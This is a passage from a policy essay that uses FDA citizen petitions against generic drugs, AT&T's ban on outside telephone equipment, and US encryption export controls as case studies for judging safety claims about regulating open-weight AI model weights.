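Brand-name drug companies have sometimes asked the FDA to hold back generics, the cheaper copies of their drugs, on safety grounds. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a generic company rely on the original maker's studies if it shows that its copy works the same way in the body. The first generic usually costs 5 to 25 percent less than the brand-name drug, and with six or more generics the price falls to about a quarter of the original. The brand-name company typically loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year, so a short delay can earn it a great deal.

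Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act or refrain from acting. Congress worried that companies were using petitions to hold up generic drugs, and in 2007 it added section 505(q) to the drug law. Under that section, the FDA may not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must now answer within 150 days, and it may dismiss a petition that a company filed mainly to cause delay and that plainly raises no valid issue.

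#### How often the petitions succeed

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined all 124 petitions filed under this section from 2011 to 2015 and attributed 92 percent to brand-name companies. Of the FDA's 109 decisions, they counted 100 (92 percent) as denials. An earlier study by Carrier found that the FDA denied 81 percent of citizen petitions in the previous decade.

Carrier and Minniti had to judge how to count 23 mixed rulings, and treated 17 as denials and six as grants. The FDA reports mixed rulings separately, and its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives totals for a longer period.

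| Outcome | Petitions filed 2011–2015 (Carrier and Minniti) | Petitions resolved in fiscal years 2008–2023 (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Denied outright | 83 | 189 |
| Granted in part | 23 | 58 |
| Granted outright | 3 | 10 |
| Withdrawn | Left out | 8 |

The FDA counted 71 percent of petitions as denied outright and 4 percent as granted. Most of the remaining difference from the 92 percent figure comes from the mixed rulings, many of which gave the petitioner very little. For example, when Allergan asked for extra tests of generic versions of its eye drug Restasis, the FDA refused but agreed to disclose which testing methods it would accept.

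In other cases the petitioner raised a valid concern. In 2011, two drug companies asked the FDA not to approve certain oxycodone painkillers unless they met limits on potentially cancer-causing impurities. The agency rejected some of the companies' requests but agreed about the limits, saying they served public health.

#### Timing

Carrier and Minniti also compared the petitions' dates with the expiry dates of patents and other legal protections. The 124 petitions concerned 129 approved drug applications. In 50 of those cases, or 39 percent, the petition came within six months of an expiry date. The FDA denied 49 of the 50. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* (2017) reports that a separate study, of petitions filed from 2000 to 2012, also found companies using them as a last-ditch defence against competition.

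A petition filed near the expiry date is suspicious, but it can have an innocent explanation. A company cannot object to a generic application until another company files one, and generic companies plan their applications around the same dates. Some drugs also have several expiry dates, so a petition is more likely to fall near one by chance. To show that companies choose their timing to cause delay, researchers would need to know how often sincere petitions would fall in the same period.

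Individual cases can be more persuasive. Bayer filed a petition about its contraceptive device Mirena one day before a patent expired. Teva filed eight petitions between 2008 and 2015 against generic versions of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug with sales of about $3 billion a year. The FDA denied all eight, the last on the day it approved a generic. Purdue withdrew a petition about OxyContin after 79 days, having already filed another on the same subject. The FDA took 191 days to resolve both, longer than the legal limit for a single petition.

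A company can gain from a petition that it expects to lose, so a low success rate need not discourage it from filing again. Copaxone's sales were about $8 million a day. If a generic would have taken half of them, a petition with a 1 percent chance of causing a 30-day delay would have protected $1.2 million in expected sales, which could easily be more than the petition cost to write.

#### What a denied petition proves

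The FDA's denial of a company's petition shows that the agency examined the request and did not think the evidence justified it, but not that the company knew this would happen. Scientists can disagree in good faith about how much testing a complex drug needs, and the FDA can be wrong. Calling the petition a pretext requires evidence that safety was not the company's real reason for filing it.

A denial also does not show that the petition delayed anything. According to Carrier and Minniti, the FDA's reports for fiscal years 2008 to 2015 attributed delays to only six petitions, which held up eight generic drugs for 9 to 138 days. They consider the agency's definition of delay too narrow. They found six generics that the FDA approved on the same day it denied a petition against them, and suspect that it held back some of those approvals until it could answer the petitions. But the FDA might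 instead have waited to answer until the generics were ready for approval. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2016, when it declined to treat a same-day denial as a sign that the petition was a sham.

In fiscal year 2023, the latest covered by the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, the agency received four of these petitions, and none delayed any of the 841 approvals to which the law applied. It resolved three petitions in 2023, down from 28 in 2017. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have contributed to the decline. In that guidance, the FDA explained how it would identify petitions meant mainly to cause delay and said it would refer them to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

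In December 2021 the FDA made such a referral, saying that a petition's primary purpose appeared to be delay and that it raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue. The FDA made no such finding in fiscal year 2023. It therefore finds pretext much less often than it denies petitions. This may be because most petitioners are sincere, or because rejecting a scientific argument is easier than proving why a company made it.

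The petitions are still better evidence of how companies use safety claims than the large firms' gains after 1962 are. Each petition has a date, a named author and a specific request, and the FDA has to answer it. If closed labs had to submit their warnings about open-weight models in a similar form, officials could record when each lab made its warnings and how often independent tests supported them.

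### Refusing to sell samples

Brand-name companies have also used safety requirements against generics. A generic company needs samples of the original drug to show that its copy is equivalent. For some dangerous drugs, the FDA requires a safety programme, such as one that allows only certified pharmacies to supply patients. Some brand-name companies cited these programmes as a reason not to sell samples to generic companies.

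Thalidomide was one of the drugs involved. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women, and doctors later used it against cancer. In 2014 the generic company Mylan sued the drug's maker, Celgene, for refusing to sell it samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug. Celgene defended its refusal on safety grounds. The two companies settled in 2019, so no trial established whether safety was the real reason.

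Everyone accepted that thalidomide could cause terrible harm. They disagreed about the marginal risk of selling samples to a company with its own precautions for testing them. The FDA could assess those precautions and had begun offering letters stating that a generic company's precautions were comparable to those in the original maker's programme, but it could not use the letters to force a sale.

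Congress changed this in December 2019 with the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act. A generic company can now sue if the original maker will not sell it enough samples on reasonable market terms. If the drug has a restrictive safety programme, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation by showing that it will handle the samples safely. The court can order the sale. If the maker had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court can also make it pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug in the meantime.

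Under the act, the FDA decides whether the generic company's precautions are good enough, rather than the company that would lose sales. The generic company can obtain its samples without proving that the safety concern was a pretext.

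## Telephone equipment: a safety claim that was put to the test

For decades American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) could keep competitors' products out of use by saying they were unsafe. Until 1956 it provided all long-distance service in the United States, and local service in areas with more than 80 percent of the country's telephones. It also made telephones and office switchboards, and forbade customers to connect those made by other companies. AT&T called such equipment "foreign attachments" and could cut off service to anyone who used it.

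AT&T put the ban in its tariffs, the documents in which a regulated company files its prices and conditions with its regulator. State regulators accepted the ban, as did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) after Congress created the agency in 1934. Officials then thought the ban necessary for a safe and effective network, according to the opinion in a later lawsuit over it, *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Oakes, 1983). AT&T said that outside devices could injure its workers and spoil other customers' service.

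### The real hazards

Engineers outside AT&T agreed that the danger existed. At the FCC's request, the National Academy of Sciences assembled a panel that included officers of AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, as well as people from computer companies and large users of the network. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful.

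The panel explained the hazards in a chapter titled *Transmission and Protection Considerations*. The most serious was electric shock. A telephone cable could hold 2,700 pairs of thin wires, and workers spliced them with bare hands because gloves were too clumsy. A badly made device that ran on household current could put 110 volts on a line, which was enough to kill someone but usually too little to trigger the line's protective equipment.

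Strong signals were another problem, because long-distance systems carried many calls on shared equipment. One overpowered signal could add noise to other people's calls or put a whole system out of service. The tariffs therefore limited the average signal reaching the telephone exchange to about 0.06 milliwatts. People who were only talking had no reason to exceed the limit, but someone sending data could reduce their own errors by using a stronger signal. Customers' self-interest would not have prevented this, so there was a good case for some kind of rule.

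A poorly designed device could also upset the electrical balance of a line and make conversations leak between neighbouring wires. Faulty dialling equipment could cause wrong numbers, false busy signals and incorrect bills. The network controlled long-distance calls with a 2,600-hertz tone, so a device that produced a similar tone could disconnect a call.

These hazards justified limits on what a device could do to the network. They did not justify banning devices that stayed within the limits.

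### From a ban to a compulsory device

The Hush-A-Phone was a shield that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private. In 1948 its maker complained to the FCC about AT&T's ban on the device, and in 1955 it lost. The FCC accepted that the shield did not harm the network but objected that it could garble speech. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Hush-a-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), noting that a caller could get the same result with a cupped hand. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

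The FCC then told AT&T to permit any device that did not injure people, damage equipment or impair the service. AT&T rewrote its tariff to allow some devices but still prohibited direct electrical connections and links to other communications systems.

The new tariff ruled out the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter had designed to connect telephone calls to two-way radios. A user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the network. Carter's company made about 4,500 of them from 1959 to 1966 and sold 3,500, according to the FCC. An FCC hearing examiner found that they had caused no noticeable technical problems apart from one trivial incident.

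In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T's ban was unreasonable. It said that whether the telephone companies had known the Carterfone was harmless was irrelevant, because they had banned it without regard to its effect. AT&T asked the commission to reconsider, arguing that connecting a system it could not control would degrade the network by definition. The FCC rejected this argument and invited AT&T to write technical standards that would exclude harmful devices.

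That October, AT&T filed a different kind of tariff, which let customers connect competitors' equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a device that AT&T would supply, install and maintain at the customer's expense. Customers also had to use AT&T's unit for dialling, though the FCC describes exceptions for some military installations and for remote or hazardous places. The FCC let the tariff take effect in December 1968 but expressly declined to approve it.

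The protective device cost about $6 a month, while AT&T charged about $1.25 a month to rent a home telephone. Litton Systems, an electronics company that competed with AT&T, estimated that the requirement added 18 to 35 percent to its customers' costs for small office systems and 8 to 20 percent for switchboards. Increases of that size would be a large example of raising rivals' costs.

AT&T did not require the device for equipment it leased to customers. Two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of switchboard. One leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from another manufacturer. The other had bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer and had to connect it through AT&T's device. AT&T could argue that it would maintain its own switchboard properly and that a customer might not, but that argument supported maintenance standards as much as a compulsory device.

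The National Academy of Sciences panel found that the protective devices could keep the network safe. Technical standards could too, if a properly authorised body certified equipment and enforced rules on its installation and maintenance. The panel left officials to choose either method or combine them, because the choice depended on economics and the structure of the industry.

### Registration and what followed

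The FCC chose certification in November 1975, after several years of committee work. Part 68 of its rules required manufacturers to register each model of equipment and show that it met limits on voltage, signal strength, line balance and dialling. Customers could then plug it in without AT&T's protective device. The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), which upheld the registration programme, explains that telephone companies had to register their equipment too, although most of what they already used was exempt. Manufacturers who found registration too burdensome could still sell equipment for use with that device.

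The standards were specific enough to test in a laboratory. A 1990s version, the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations*, required that no foreseeable failure put more than 70 volts on a telephone connection for over a second, signalling voltages aside.

The FCC extended the programme to office systems in 1976, but only if they contained protective circuits. Lawsuits delayed it until October 1977, and the FCC dropped the requirement for those circuits in April 1978, thirty years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

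The best evidence about harm predates registration. About 1,600 independent telephone companies and various government agencies had connected to AT&T's network without the protective device. Even so, AT&T never proved a single case of harm from a competitor's equipment, either to the FCC or in the Litton trial.

Evidence from the following decades is less direct. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) handed standard-setting and equipment approval to private bodies. The FCC concluded that this would reduce costs and delays without measurably increasing the possibility of harm to the network. It probably would not have done this if registered equipment had often caused damage, but its conclusion is weaker evidence than a count of incidents would be.

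Competition also seems to have grown. Cybertelecom (2016) says that opening the network made room for modems, fax machines and answering machines, and calls it a precondition for the internet. By 1997 the industry's trade association had more than 570 member companies that made, sold or distributed telecommunications equipment, according to the Federal Register (1997). Membership is a weak measure of competition because it does not show how much each company sold, and cheaper electronics would have attracted new companies under almost any rule.

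### Litton's case against AT&T

Litton began selling office telephone systems in 1971. Within a year and a half it was making nearly a quarter of all sales by AT&T's competitors. In September 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, announced that AT&T would oppose certification, and Litton left the market early the next year. It later sued AT&T for using its control of the network to monopolise the equipment market.

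The trial lasted five months. The judge asked the jurors to decide whether AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith to exclude competition, or because it believed the proposals would not adequately protect its workers, its customers and the network. The judge also told them that the law protects a company's attempts to influence officials, even if success would hurt its competitors and the process causes delay. The company loses that protection if it suppresses competition by knowingly filing baseless claims or misleading an agency.

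The jurors saw AT&T's internal documents. In early 1968, before the company adopted the protective device, managers had asked a task force to build the strongest case against letting customers own equipment. Even that group rejected the device as a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended approving types of equipment instead. An AT&T representative on an FCC advisory committee apparently wrote in 1971 that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". The next year, the head of an AT&T research division recommended dropping the requirement.

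In 1973 AT&T gave the FCC studies in which certain private lines with customers' own equipment produced at least 50 percent more trouble reports. The figures did not show what caused the trouble, and the studies' author did not believe they proved anything. AT&T had decided that March to oppose certification but stayed on the advisory committee developing the standards. An internal memorandum on tactics had warned that leaving would speed up decisions in favour of certification.

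AT&T also struggled to supply the device it required. In New England it missed the delivery date for 76 percent of requests, by an average of ten days. An executive at Ohio Bell, one of its local companies, asked how AT&T could keep insisting on a device it could not provide.

AT&T argued that a large company will always contain people who disagree. It said that harm was hard to document because a wrong number or a burst of noise leaves no trace, and because the protective device was working. It had also feared that it would raise antitrust problems if it certified competitors' equipment itself. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products, poor management and a bribery scandal.

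After eight days the jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, delayed supplying the devices, and refused to sell the wiring inside customers' buildings on reasonable terms. After further deliberation, it found that AT&T had also filed the original tariff in bad faith. But it rejected Litton's two conspiracy claims. It awarded Litton $91,990,000 as a competitor and $268,243 as a customer that had paid for the devices. Antitrust law tripled the total to about $277 million.

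The appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983. It had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Litton, so it decided only that a reasonable jury could have reached these findings. The trial judge had excluded a 1969 decision in which New York's regulator called a much cheaper version of the device reasonable. The appeals judges found this hard to justify, but not serious enough to require a new trial. When General Dynamics later sued AT&T, Judge Nordberg allowed AT&T to contest the same issues again.

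The verdict is still much stronger evidence of pretext than the FDA's denials of drug companies' petitions, because the jurors could compare AT&T's public claims with what its staff had written privately. Their finding is also compatible with the National Academy of Sciences' conclusion, because outside equipment could be dangerous even if AT&T did not honestly believe its device was needed. The FCC had to act without most of these documents, but it could ask for examples of harm and consider whether standards would prevent it.

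### Why filing a tariff gave no immunity

AT&T also argued that antitrust law could not punish it for dealing with a regulator. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, protects the right to petition the government. It allows companies to ask for a rule that would hurt their competitors, even if that is their only reason for asking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* criticises the doctrine for sharply limiting scrutiny of corrupt and deceptive political practices.

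Oakes and one other judge held that the doctrine did not cover AT&T's tariff. AT&T itself had made the business decision and then filed it, as the law required. It could have withdrawn the requirement at any time by filing another tariff. Its power to exclude Litton came from its control of the network, and the FCC had never approved the requirement. If filing a tariff gave immunity, a procedure meant to restrain monopolies would protect them.

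All three judges agreed on a second ground, that the doctrine does not protect a sham, in which a company uses an official process to injure a competitor through the process itself. They thought the jury could conclude that AT&T had no realistic hope of winning FCC approval for its device and was trying to delay its defeat.

By contrast, a closed lab that asked Congress to require a licence to publish weights would be seeking a government decision, so the doctrine would normally protect it even if its motive was entirely commercial. Legislators therefore cannot count on antitrust courts to deter self-interested safety claims.

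### Why state regulators backed AT&T

Several state utility commissions and their national association also supported the protective device, for a financial reason that had little to do with safety. State commissions kept home telephone service cheap by letting companies charge more than cost for business equipment and extension telephones. If businesses bought their equipment elsewhere, this subsidy could shrink. The association estimated that looser rules on connecting equipment would cost consumers $360–740 million a year by 1980.

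The Fourth Circuit answered that states could raise the money in other ways, such as higher charges for business lines. The FCC had also promised relief to telephone companies that could show serious economic injury. Judge Widener, dissenting, thought the FCC should have studied the effect on household bills first. Telephone companies had lost little revenue so far, but Widener pointed out that few people would buy a telephone if they had to rent a protective device for it.

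The state regulators were defending cheap home service, which was a public benefit. That was a reason to find another subsidy, but it wasn't evidence that competitors' telephones were dangerous. The regulators' support also added little independent evidence about safety. According to History of Computer Communications, the association and seventeen state commissions investigated the possible harms but had to ask AT&T for data.

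### Telephones and model weights

AT&T's argument that it could not control outside equipment resembles the complaint that developers cannot control open weights. The FCC was right to ask what harm a lack of control would cause, and officials should ask the same about a model. They could also follow the FCC in applying their standards to the incumbent's products as well as its competitors'.

Part 68 worked because telephone equipment connected to the network through a plug. The FCC's *Signal power limitations* applied "at the interface", so a laboratory could measure a device's output without knowing anything about the conversation. Open weights have no such boundary, because the danger depends on what people do with the model's answers. For example, the same analysis of a software flaw can help an attacker or a defender.

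Mistakes were also easier to correct with telephone equipment than they would be with open-weight models. A telephone company could disconnect a faulty device, and the FCC could revoke a model's registration under a procedure listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999). Revoking the approval of an open-weight model would not affect the copies that people already had.

This difference affects how much a clean record proves. Suppose 3,000 telephone devices have each had an independent chance to cause harm, and none has done so. If the chance had been 1 in 1,000 for each device, a record that clean would occur only about 5 percent of the time:

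(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Officials could reasonably conclude that the risk per device was lower than that, and accept it if the likely result was a noisy line. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would help someone start a pandemic would be far more serious, and there have been too few releases of powerful models to rule it out by experience, so regulators would have to rely more on tests before release. AT&T itself saw the legal danger in certifying its competitors' equipment, which is a good reason not to let closed labs decide whether open-weight models pass those tests.

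## Encryption export controls: a security argument made by the state against industry

In the American dispute over encryption, the government made the security argument and the country's largest software companies opposed it, whereas AT&T had made a safety argument that protected its own sales. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until 2000 the US government restricted exports of products that did this well, because its security agencies wanted to read foreign communications.

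### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its near-monopoly began to weaken in 1976, when the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could overhear. That year the government also approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for civilian use, and Congress passed the Arms Export Control Act. The State Department administered the act and treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed its permission to sell strong encryption products abroad.

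The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that by the 1990s the department's list of munitions included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values. Each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, but adds almost no work for the user.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 1 billion a second |
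|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, took three and a half hours to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 250 ordinary workstations. Export-grade encryption was therefore weak enough for a student to break, let alone an intelligence agency.

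Americans could legally use encryption of any strength inside the country. Netscape offered them a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave foreign customers a 40-bit version. But producing two versions cost money, and some companies sold only a weak version. The National Research Council found that the export controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption in the United States too.

### What the security agencies feared

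*Encryption's Bounty*, in The Ethical Spectacle, cites a court opinion quoting a State Department official, who said the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets "deny the United States Government access to information vital to national security interests." The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) worried instead about wiretaps, which it relied on in cases of terrorism, kidnapping and organised crime. A court order to tap a telephone would be useless if agents could not understand the conversation. Most of these cases were domestic, so the FBI benefited mainly from the controls' effect on products sold in the United States.

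The agencies were right that encryption could defeat surveillance. Denning's *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* describes a conflict between "code making" and "code breaking", and notes that code making protects companies from espionage, private records from intruders and military secrets from foreign governments. A policy designed to preserve code breaking would weaken some of that protection.

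The NSA would collect less intelligence if strong encryption spread, whereas banks, exporters and their customers would bear most of the losses from weak encryption. Officials who are responsible for only one of these losses can give it too much weight without any company influencing them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would not cover this mistake, because the definition requires action by an industry, but the mistake could harm the public as much as capture would. A security agency assessing open-weight models could make the same mistake if it recorded every attack that used one but not the intrusions that defenders stopped with the same models.

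### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while still letting the government listen. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts and give one to each of two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip would send the key for that call in a data field, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both parts of the permanent key, decrypt the key for the call and listen.

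Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy Clipper telephones itself and make them easier to export. AT&T, which had been preparing to sell an encrypted telephone with a different cipher, agreed to use Clipper instead.

Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and criminals could use other encryption. The cipher was also secret, so most outside experts could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the access mechanism. The chip checked the special data field with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 values. Someone could try random fields until one passed, then use the chip's strong encryption without sending a key that investigators could recover.

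Few people bought the telephones, but the government kept pursuing the idea. In late 1996 it moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and, as the Federalist Society describes, allowed exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan to develop recovery features. The government was now using export licences to obtain a design that Congress had not required.

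### A coalition against the rule

Microsoft, Netscape and other large software companies campaigned against the controls, as did civil liberties groups. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption". Most academic cryptographers who spoke publicly agreed, though Dorothy Denning, who wrote the paper on code making and code breaking, had supported Clipper.

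Software companies that wanted foreign sales and civil liberties groups that wanted privacy formed a coalition, but it opposed a rule instead of supporting one. The export controls had little commercial support beyond a few firms that made Clipper chips or sold key-recovery products. Foreign encryption companies probably gained the most. Inferring the law's purpose from its effects, as Stigler advised, could therefore lead an analyst to conclude mistakenly that Washington wrote it to help competitors in Germany and Israel.

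The case also shows that a rule can raise rivals' costs only if it applies to them. American export controls did not bind foreign companies selling from their own countries. Similarly, an American law requiring a licence to publish weights would burden Amazon's Ergo but not Moonshot's models, unless the law also restricted their use in the United States. A closed lab seeking protection from Chinese competitors would gain more from an import ban.

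### The evidence against the controls

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. Its 16-member committee included Martin Hellman, former NSA deputy director Ann Caracristi, and Raymond Ozzie, who had created the business software Lotus Notes. The committee concluded in 1996 that the country should promote widespread use of cryptography because the benefits outweighed the difficulties for law enforcement and intelligence. It recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", starting with easier export of 56-bit DES. According to Tech Monitor, the committee opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow but accepted pilot projects.

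Thirteen of the committee's members had security clearances and received secret briefings. The National Research Council reports that they concluded the public could debate the policy reasonably without the classified details. This mattered because officials often answered critics by saying that the decisive facts were secret, and a committee with members from both sides had seen some of those facts and did not find them decisive.

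The White House did not fully accept this argument. When President Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department in November 1996, he stated in the order that exports could harm national security even if foreigners sold comparable products. He added that courts and the public could not examine whether such products were available abroad without exposing classified information. Critics therefore needed evidence that the government could not keep secret, and they found it in foreign companies' product catalogues.

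#### Counting foreign products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The total had grown by 149 since December 1997, and at least 167 of the products used strong ciphers. The researchers, based mainly at George Washington University, judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, and found that foreign companies were using the American controls as a selling point.

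The 167 strong products mattered more than the total, because a foreign product with a 40-bit key would not have protected anyone from NSA surveillance. The count also did not measure how many people used the strong products. An obscure program from Estonia was less of a problem for the agencies than strong encryption built into every copy of Windows.

Balenson worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software and would benefit from looser controls. But anyone could check whether the listed products existed, so his employer's interest gave little reason to reject the count. Industry lobbyists had been making the same claim with less support. FEE quotes one who said there were "a lot of 128-bit products already out there".

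The government also responded to foreign availability through diplomacy. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on common rules for encryption. These rules could reduce the difference between American and foreign products, but they could not restrict companies in countries outside the group or remove software already on the internet.

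#### Bernstein and published code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, along with its source code. The government told him to submit the work for review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, an account by EFF, the civil liberties group that supported his lawsuit. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules violated the right to free speech.

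Officials treated printed code differently from electronic code. In 1994 they let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook that contained complete encryption programs, but required a licence to export a diskette with the same programs. A foreign programmer could type in the code from the book, so the licence requirement delayed foreign access to working copies by little more than the time the typing took.

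In May 1999, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that officials had too much freedom to refuse permission to publish. But in September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then changed its rules, and the court never issued a final decision on the question. Other judges had ruled for the government in similar cases. *Bernstein* put pressure on officials but did not establish a right to publish encryption code.

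It is hard to say how much each piece of evidence contributed to the policy change. The government announced looser rules on September 16, 1999, four months after the panel's decision and three months after the product count. By then more than half of House members had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that this bill and a similar one in the Senate went no further after committees reported them. Still, the bills gave officials another reason to act before Congress did. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says only that the count "arguably" led to changes.

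### What changed in 2000

Under new rules that took effect on January 14, 2000, American companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after the government had reviewed the product. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* says the policy rested on review before sale, reports after export, and licensing that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

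The rules were even looser for source code that was publicly available and carried no fee for commercial use. A programmer could post it online without prior review by sending the government a copy or the web address. Programmers still could not knowingly send it to countries under embargo, but posting it where people in those countries might download it did not count as doing so, which meant the government had largely stopped trying to control copies it could not track.

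Software companies had lobbied for the liberalisation and gained from it. That does not make it corrosive capture, in which industry obtains weaker regulation than the public interest requires. The National Research Council had favoured relaxation on public-interest grounds, although the 2000 rules went further than the first step it proposed, which was to free 56-bit products.

### The costs and the time gained

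Some of the harm from the old export rules appeared fifteen years later. To comply, programmers had built weak export modes into the software that protects websites. Many of these modes stayed in place after 2000, partly because old programs might still need them and partly through neglect.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker between a user and a website trick both into using a 512-bit export-grade public key. Public keys are longer than the secret keys in the table because attackers break them by factoring a large number rather than by trying every key. Breaking a 512-bit key took hours and cost about $100 in rented computing power. More than a third of websites with trusted encryption certificates, including the NSA's own, accepted such keys at the time.

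Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited an export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse the results. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break a connection that used that prime in about a minute, which put 7 percent of the million most popular websites at risk. Software companies share the blame because they could have removed the weak modes years earlier, but without the export controls they would have had much less reason to create them.

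Nobody has shown publicly that criminals exploited either flaw on a large scale. The greater harm may have come in the 1990s, when foreign users of American software had only weak protection, but researchers have no good estimate of that harm.

The controls could also keep strong encryption out of ordinary use, even though a careful spy could obtain it elsewhere. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies made the most popular software. A count of foreign products could miss this benefit. The National Research Council found the controls reasonably effective at containing exports of American encryption hardware, though software was much harder to control. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually instead of repealing them immediately, which also gave the agencies time to adjust.

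The export controls probably gave intelligence agencies some years of easier access to messages. Nobody outside the agencies can say how many useful messages they read as a result, or whether they would have obtained the same information in other ways. The evidence also indicates that the burdens of the controls fell mostly on other people.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US government returned to these questions in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced export controls on advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control on weights applied to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule barred exports of those weights to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the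 AI Diffusion Rule* explains that in most of the world, only companies based in the United States or close American allies could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

The rule exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that, for now, the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* also connects the exemption to the difficulty of containing published copies. The same difficulty had helped free public encryption code from export controls in 2000.

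Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if their training exceeded the threshold. This was sensible, since guarding a closed model's weights prevents little if anyone can download a better model. With the 93-day lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the exemption would free a typical leading closed model from the controls after roughly three months.

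The rule burdened closed labs' weights but not those of their open-weight competitors, so it did not fit the usual accusation against closed labs. But the burden was modest, because closed labs mostly sell access to their models and seldom ship the weights abroad.

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* dates the start of the withdrawal to that announcement. The government never enforced the weight control, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

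### Where a control could still act

By September 2026 the Commerce Department had issued an order under export law against two closed, hosted models from Anthropic. Foreigners could use these models without the weights leaving the country. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls, opened with that order and argued that controls could still work on published weights if applied at the right chokepoints.

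Hardware gives officials a chokepoint that they lacked with encryption, because an encryption program could run on a home computer in the 1990s. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters took up half a byte, the weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would require about 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Officials could restrict sales of those processors to certain buyers, or require cloud companies to check who rents them. These measures would miss people who already had the hardware or used smaller models.

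Controls on the download itself would be harder to enforce and more damaging. Just Security argues that they would make developers check each user's identity, which would destroy open access, and that they would do little about misuse inside the United States.

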